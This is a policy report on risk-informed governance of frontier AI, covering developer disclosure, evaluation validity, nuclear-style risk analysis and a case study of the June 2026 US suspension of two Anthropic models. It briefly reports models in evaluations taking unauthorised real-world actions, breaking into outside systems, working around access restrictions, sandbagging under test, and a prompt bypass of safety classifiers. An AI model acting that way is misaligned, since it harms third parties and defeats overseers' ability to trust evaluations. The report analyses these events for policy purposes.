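# Risk-informed national AI policy: developer transparency, safety metrics and the state's capacity to evaluate frontier AI

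## Why governments know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it

A national AI policy is risk-informed when what the government does depends on evidence about what AI systems can do, how likely they are to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. The most relevant policies here concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A single general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Because models keep improving, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day rather than by a fixed score.

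A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models. "Developer" here means the company that trains a frontier model and decides on its release. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Governments do not train frontier models, so most of what they know about them comes directly or indirectly from developers.

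### From training to release

To build a frontier model, developers first collect data from across the internet and clean it. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand and cannot always predict them, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do.

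Testing overlaps with internal use, when a company's staff use the model before the public can. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Even then, only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it.

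A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own computers and selling access, which lets the developer watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Alternatively, it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and alter, but it cannot recall those copies.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one in 2026 on another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers told the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. A model that succeeds has shown some of the skill needed for a real intrusion.

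A safeguard is a measure that makes harmful use or behaviour of a model less likely. The simplest example is a filter, which is software that detects and blocks harmful questions or answers. Testers can switch the filter off because it is separate from the model. AISI tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the test measured the model's ability but not how well those safeguards work.

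### Where harm can arise

The most familiar danger is that people will misuse a model after its release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Misuse can also begin inside the company. Staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual filters, and Delaney and colleagues count employees and contractors with privileged access among the main threats from internal models.

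A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In nine of AISI's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

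AI systems can cause harm before they are released. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if it leaked, was stolen or went wrong in internal use. By September 2026 there were actual cases, with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covering four incidents in which Claude models, supposedly working in a sealed simulation, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training.

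OpenAI's safeguards now differ by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release. A government that starts examining a model only when it is released misses the research and internal-use stages.

### What the developer holds

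A developer knows what data went into its model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of this never becomes public. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and people seeking evidence from them. One is access to the model, which outsiders need to test it on new inputs. Another is access to usage logs, the main record of how a system behaves in practice. Computing power and in-house tools also matter, since an outsider who obtained the logs might be unable to search them. After finding the fourth break-in by its models into outside systems, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. Few public bodies could run such a search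 even if they had the transcripts.

Outsiders know least about unreleased models. When a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often responds. Internal use doesn't get this scrutiny, and governments generally lack even basic visibility into it, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). What governments should ask for is also unsettled. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore starts by identifying which facts about a model's capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance would be worth reporting.

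Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold this information, since rivals could copy training methods and some details would help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues accept such reasons as legitimate but note that secrecy can also conceal the use of unlicensed data. Developers also have less incentive to look for problems than the public would want, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between what companies and governments know to widen if companies hold back models that speed up AI research for fear of helping competitors.

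The gap has limits, though. Developers publish test results with their releases, and Anthropic itself disclosed its models' unintended actions and briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government websites. Anyone can also test models with downloadable weights. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government can therefore learn a good deal about what frontier models could do some months ago without needing a developer's permission.

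Governments also hold knowledge that companies lack, such as classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The think tank IFP expects the US testing centre to need other agencies' help in building evaluations for those dangers. But governments see only what developers choose to show them of the newest models and the records of how people use them.

### What a government cannot decide well

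IFP lists questions that US policymakers face and mostly cannot answer. At what level of capability do downloadable models pose an unacceptable biological risk? How far ahead of Chinese competitors are American developers, and what does that mean for export controls? Do foreign models contain hidden backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure? Each question concerns a measurable fact that directly affects a decision about whether to restrict something.

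The government got the facts late when Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived. According to IFP, the White House responded by hastily assembling a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February. IFP wants more money for the federal testing centre, so it has a reason to stress how unprepared the government was, but CISA's lack of access doesn't depend on IFP's interpretation.

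Bengio and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. Better information shortens the wait but does not remove the dilemma, because even developers lack some of the science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that comprehensive evidence lets governments judge when and how to act, and act decisively at an early stage if the evidence supports it.

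### Bletchley, Seoul and the renamings

Governments began to address this problem in 2023. The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Before the summit, his government had asked developers to publish their safety policies and had issued a list of nine possible practices for comparison, including sharing information with governments and deciding in advance how much risk to accept. At the summit, the UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. The US founded a counterpart the same month within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. The countries at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*.

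At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Most frameworks use if-then rules, which require stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows a framework in use. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, under a rule that the company had both written and applied itself.

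Governments agreed at Seoul to link their testing institutes in an international network. The two founding members, the UK and the US, then changed course. In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which observers took as a sign that it would set aside questions such as algorithmic bias. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and redirected it towards national security and foreign AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that censorship and regulation had for too long been used under the guise of national security.

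Most of these arrangements still exist in late 2026, in uneven health. AISI remains a research organisation within the UK's science and technology department and has what it calls priority access to top models. The international network continues under a new name, with the UK as coordinator. CAISI changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position is weaker. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and recently received an informal request to report to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. It has not fallen silent altogether. On 24 November it put out NIST's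 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance open for public comment until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.)

The Seoul commitments have lasted too. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and California, New York and the EU have since made parts of this practice a legal requirement. In the US, federal testing still depends on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

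### Disclosure, measurement and the capacity to check

A government that knows less about frontier AI than the companies building it needs those companies to disclose what they know. It also needs measurements that show what people think they show, and its own staff, equipment and access so that it can check the disclosures and the measurements.

Disclosure alone can leave officials with test scores they cannot interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that good test results before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even sound measurement achieves little if the developer does not hand over the model, or if nobody outside the company knows that the model exists.

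The state's capacity to evaluate AI tends to lag behind developer transparency and safety metrics. Taylor, who founded the US centre and now runs an AI company, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Even if a developer runs excellent tests and discloses them fully, a government without that capacity has only the developer's word that the tests took place as described. Without disclosure, even skilled testers can examine only the models that companies release or choose to lend them, and without valid measures they may officially report that a dangerous model is safe.

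## What it means for a policy to be risk-informed

A government that has honest disclosures, sound measurements and staff who can check both still has to decide how to act on that evidence. Much of the vocabulary for making such decisions comes from engineers who studied nuclear reactors, and it starts with a definition of risk.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The answers make a list in which each line describes a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do. The risk is the whole list:

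R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In a list of risks from a frontier model, one entry might describe criminals using the model to break into a hospital's network, with estimates of how likely this is within a year and how many patients would suffer. Another might describe thieves copying the model's weights.

Risk differs from hazard, which is only the source of danger. The ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but Kaplan and Garrick point out that the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*. A model's ability to write attack software is likewise a hazard. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets defend themselves. An evaluation that measures only ability therefore omits much of what determines the risk.

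Kaplan and Garrick represented risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They thought the common definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequence, was misleading because it equates rare disasters with frequent nuisances. A one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 both have a product of 1, yet a government might tolerate the small loss and make a great effort to avoid the large one. Where the probabilities are uncertain, they drew a family of curves, which lets an analyst report with 90% confidence that accidents of a given size happen no more often than a given rate.

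No list of possible accidents is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, which in 1975 made the first systematic estimates of the probability of reactor accidents, said they worried most about the accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability to assign it. The absence of any such accident so far is always available as evidence. It is strong evidence after decades of running similar reactors, but much weaker for frontier models, because each generation can do things that earlier ones could not and may have a clean record of only a few months.

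### Why the nuclear regulator rejected "risk-based"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, adopted the three questions as its definition of risk. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) also defined "risk-informed" for the agency.

Most of its existing rules were "deterministic", meaning that regulators chose a set of accidents that a plant had to survive and required safety systems that could prevent or contain them. Such rules explicitly address what can go wrong and what the consequences are, but they account for likelihood only through the choice of accidents.

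At the opposite extreme, a "risk-based" approach bases the decision solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. The NRC declined to endorse this approach because the assessments were too uncertain and might leave out whole accident sequences. It still accepted calculations for narrower purposes, such as showing that a site meets a limit on radiation dose.

A risk-informed approach lies between the two. The regulator considers the results of risk assessment together with other factors, including engineering judgment, safety margins and defence in depth (successive protections, so that safety never depends on a single one). The evidence can justify relaxing a rule that is stricter than the danger warrants or tightening one that is too lax. Analysts can also test whether a conclusion still holds when a key assumption changes.

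A risk-based rule for AI might forbid releasing any model whose estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is above one in 10,000, whatever else officials knew. Under a risk-informed policy, officials would consider that estimate along with their confidence in it, the model's benefits and the drawbacks of delay. Even after more than two decades of practice with reactors, the NRC would not base decisions on numbers alone. Its reason for caution is stronger for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

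### Precaution and risk tiers

A precautionary policy treats possible serious harm as a reason for protection before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Developers sometimes take the same approach. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards against biological misuse without having to show that such misuse was probable. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) uses the phrase "precautionary measure" for these safeguards.

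Under a risk-informed policy, policymakers would also consider how probable the harm is and how much of a burden the protection imposes. Often they would reach the same decision, since a protection against a terrible outcome is worth having if the burden is small, even when the outcome is unlikely. The two approaches lead to different decisions when the burden is large. Holding back a model also holds back whatever good it would have done, and a rule based only on the dangers of release leaves out that loss. Kaplan and Garrick similarly pointed out that any alternative to building reactors has its own list of scenarios, which is just as incomplete.

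The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and most other uses are left alone. Legislators assessed the risk of whole categories in advance. A recruitment tool counts as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, and a good test result would seldom change its tier. Companies can therefore predict which rules apply to them. Tiers work less well for a frontier model, which can serve uses in all of them. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, including evaluation of the most capable ones.

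A tier also labels a risk without estimating it. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, notes that qualitative assessments generally produce adjectives, such as "small", while quantitative ones compute the probability and consequences of a failure. An official can't compare a "high-risk" label with the known cost of a delay.

### Which finding would have changed the decision?

Almost any government can cite evidence for its policies, so a better way to judge whether a policy is risk-informed is to ask which finding would have led to a different decision. If no evaluation result could have changed the decision, the evaluation had no influence on it, however good it was. One can ask the same question about real cases, such as the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

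Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units. Delaying the release would prevent that harm but cause a loss of 3 units. Without further evidence, the expected loss is 5 units (5% of 100) from releasing the model and 3 units from delaying it, so the government should delay the release even though the model is probably safe.

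Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so about 30% of flagged models (40 out of 135) are dangerous. It passes the other 865, of which 10 (about 1.2%) are dangerous.

After a flag, releasing the model has an expected loss of about 30 units, so delay is better. After a pass, the expected loss from release is about 1.2 units, which is less than the 3 units lost by delaying. Out of 1,000 models, a government that follows the test delays 135, losing 3 units on each, and releases 865, of which 10 do 100 units of harm each. It loses 1,405 units in total, or about 1.4 per model. Without the test, it would delay every model and lose 3 units on each, so the test is worth up to 1.6 units per model, even though most of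 its flags are false alarms.

This depends on the test being as good as officials believe. Bengio and colleagues report that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is called "sandbagging". Suppose that for this reason the test catches only 30% of dangerous models. Then 35 of the 50 dangerous models pass, and a government that trusts the result loses about 3.8 units per model. It would do better to ignore the test and delay every release.

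### When nobody knows the 5%

The least realistic number in the example is the 5%. For a new kind of model, nobody can look up the chance that it is dangerous. Call this chance *p*. A government that always releases expects to lose 100*p*, and one that always delays loses 3. A government that follows the original test delays a share of models equal to 0.1 + 0.7*p*, at a cost of 3 each, and releases a share of 0.2*p* that are dangerous, at a cost of 100 each. Its expected loss is therefore

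3(0.1 + 0.7*p*) + 100(0.2*p*) = 0.3 + 22.1*p*.

Comparing the three losses shows when the test is useful.

| Initial chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without it | Best choice with the test | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.1 | Release whatever the result | 0.1 |
| 1% | Release | 1.0 | Follow the test | 0.5 |
| 5% | Delay | 3.0 | Follow the test | 1.4 |
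| 10% | Delay | 3.0 | Follow the test | 2.5 |
| 20% | Delay | 3.0 | Delay whatever the result | 3.0 |

Following the test is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 0.4% and 12%, so officials do not need to know whether it is 2% or 8%. Below that range, even a flagged model is safe enough to release, and above it, even a model that passes is too dangerous.

If a dangerous release would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the range of *p* in which the test is useful falls to between about 0.004% and 0.13%. If *p* is 5%, the government should delay release regardless of this test's result, and only a test that missed fewer than about one in 200 dangerous models could justify release. Here a risk-informed policy leads to the same decision as a precautionary one, but it also gives developers the standard of evidence they would have to meet to change that decision.

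### Harms without a track record

The argument for governing frontier AI this way has three premises: people can estimate the risks well enough to rank the options, they can do so before the decision is made, and decision-makers will heed the estimates.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the first premise for the most extreme harms. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that claims about human extinction must be somewhat speculative, since concrete evidence might come too late. But governments have to set priorities, and they spend little on other speculative risks, such as an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that expressing a guess as a percentage gives it undeserved authority.

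Kaplan and Garrick answered the general complaint that there is too little data to use probability. They used "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that has never occurred. On their view, a lack of data is a reason to use probability. A government that declines to give a number but allows the release in the example without a test is still acting as if the chance of danger were below 3%.

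This answer is good enough for many government decisions. Researchers can measure whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task by comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers focus on this sort of comparison to assess what it calls marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to the risk already posed by earlier technologies such as search engines.

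The answer is much weaker for extinction. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same estimate. Yet the California report describes experts who read similar evidence and disagree about whether society-wide harm is decades away or could come within months. If one adviser says 0.01% and another says 20%, the calculation in the example only restates each adviser's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not treat such figures as measurements, but that does not mean it should act as if the danger were zero. Wide disagreement is also a good reason to pay for better evidence.

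Doubts about the estimates can also become a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should not change existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Reaching that understanding could take a very long time if nobody has a duty to study those risks.

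### Evidence that comes too late

Even a good risk estimate is useless if it arrives after the decision. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each launch would still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

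Governments are slow as well. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Their own February 2026 report illustrates the delay. It drew on evidence published before December 2025 and described agents that could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. By September, OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

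This mismatch is part of the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues say commercial pressure and slow institutions make the dilemma worse because they remain even when the evidence is available. Their report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes measures that do not require certainty. A developer can release a model to a small group first, which leaves more remedies open if something goes wrong. It can also layer imperfect safeguards so that one failure does less damage.

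Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. In response, the report defines evidence broadly, to include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The report's best example comes from the oil industry. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. Useful predictions existed long before most of the damage, but the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty.

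The report also uses the early internet as an example of a missed opportunity. Researchers had warned about weak security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines on the network, got out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but left the underlying design alone, and the flaws became much harder to fix once businesses and households depended on the network. Historical parallels like these are suggestive at best, since the report uses cases in which early warnings turned out to be right. It acknowledges that AI companies may not behave as oil and tobacco companies did.

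The California report's main proposal is to design policy so that it produces evidence for later decisions. A government that knows too little to ban or permit something can still require developers to publish information about their models, give outside researchers access, protect whistleblowers and set up a system for reporting harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, similarly asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

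Casper and colleagues explain why this avoids much of the dilemma. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner, because reporting supplies the missing evidence.

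Critics might object that reporting burdens developers and makes heavier regulation more likely. Casper and colleagues think the burden is light because leading developers have already promised many of the same practices, and they see nothing wrong with new rules if the reported information persuades lawmakers to pass them. Their argument is more convincing for large developers than for small ones, and the California report warns against requirements that favour established companies. Reporting improves later decisions, but it cannot prevent harm that occurs before the first reports arrive, and neither work resolves this limitation.

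Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can also wait so long that they lose the ability to act. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, and the paper examines what could make such restraint impossible. It considers an agreement to ban training above a certain amount of computing power, which would work only while dangerous models need large, visible collections of chips. Each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. Even at the lowest estimate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years.

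A dangerous model is harder to control once it exists. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run the finished model, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the public release of a dangerous model. No one can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so Barnett advises acting early, with steps that include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring developers to report on their models' capabilities.

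The worked example assumed that delay would always remain an option. Barnett argues that it may not, so early steps to preserve that option are valuable even to a government that never uses it. The argument is strongest for low-cost measures such as reporting. Because nobody can see the point of no return, anyone could cite it at any time to support any restriction, so the cost of each measure matters a great deal. Barnett calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them, and one proposal, limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, would affect businesses immediately.

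### Politics

The third premise concerns officials, who may have a good estimate in time and still ignore it because of an election, a lobby or a prior commitment. Tobacco is the standard example. The California report recounts that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s and that the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota.

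Those who want delay can also appeal to evidence. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The industries funded research that cast doubt on the danger, then said the science was too unsettled for action. Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same in AI, where companies employ or fund many of the researchers. A 2024 article called for evidence-based AI policy, and they criticise it for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. Such ties don't make the article's argument wrong, but readers would want to know about them.

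A formal commitment to use evidence doesn't by itself make a policy risk-informed. In 2021 the Biden administration told federal agencies to base their decisions on the best available science and data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that reaches US regulators through public comments on AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they already support, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of options. An agency that hears mostly from advocates could cite a great deal of research and still consider only some of the options.

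Politics has a proper place in these decisions, because testing cannot determine how much risk a country should accept. Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. A minister who reads the evidence and decides that a model's benefits justify its dangers is still making a risk-informed decision, provided that different evidence could have changed it.

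The premise also doesn't have to hold every time, but what officials do when they ignore the evidence makes a large difference. Suppose the government in the example follows the test half the time and delays the rest of the time. Its average loss is about 2.2 units, which is still better than the 3 it would lose with no test. If it instead releases the model whenever it ignores the test, its average loss is about 3.2, which is worse than if it had never tested and always delayed. Officials are less likely to ignore a test if they announce beforehand what they will do for each result, because they would then have to break their promise in public.

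## A test of the idea: the US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models offline and kept restrictions on them for 18 days. It had not announced beforehand what kind of finding would lead it to do this. It acted because of a report of a weakness in one model's safeguards, so evidence played some part, but the government, the company and outside experts disagreed about how serious the weakness was.

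### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

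Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of this protection. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the findings on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

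Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow and posed little danger. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including those who worked for Anthropic.

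Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### Export control as a tool against a released model

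Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules would otherwise allow. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters suit emergencies because the department can send them without first publishing a rule.

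Nobody had used such a letter against an AI model before. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds several new features in the letter. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights, but Lutnick appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. He also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

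The order's scope was also new. One of the legal provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that ground. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

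Export control was also an odd remedy for a weakness in safeguards. The letter restricted only foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company with reliable identity checks could have complied and still left the bypass available to every American user.

### What the government knew, and who decided

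The government stated a risk. Reuters saw the letter and reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But Lutnick gave no specifics. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible bypass. Neither the public accounts of the letter nor officials' later remarks include an estimate of how likely military-intelligence use was or how much damage it could do.

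Amazon's report was the main piece of evidence. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a White House official who said that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence service, and felt it had "proof". Another official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. This leaves open whether the tests came before or after the order.

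Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the adviser David Sacks. The official who spoke to Axios said that Lutnick, who signed the letter, acted at President Trump's direction.

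Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a source who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the bypass. But a couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls over a foreign telecommunications company that they believed had Chinese ties, and Anthropic had cut off that company's access. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable was released.

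This second worry helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted organisations were already using that version with fewer safeguards, so a hole in Fable's classifiers reveals little about how dangerous it was. The important question was whether those organisations could be trusted.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said there had been no interagency review and none was required, because the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters.

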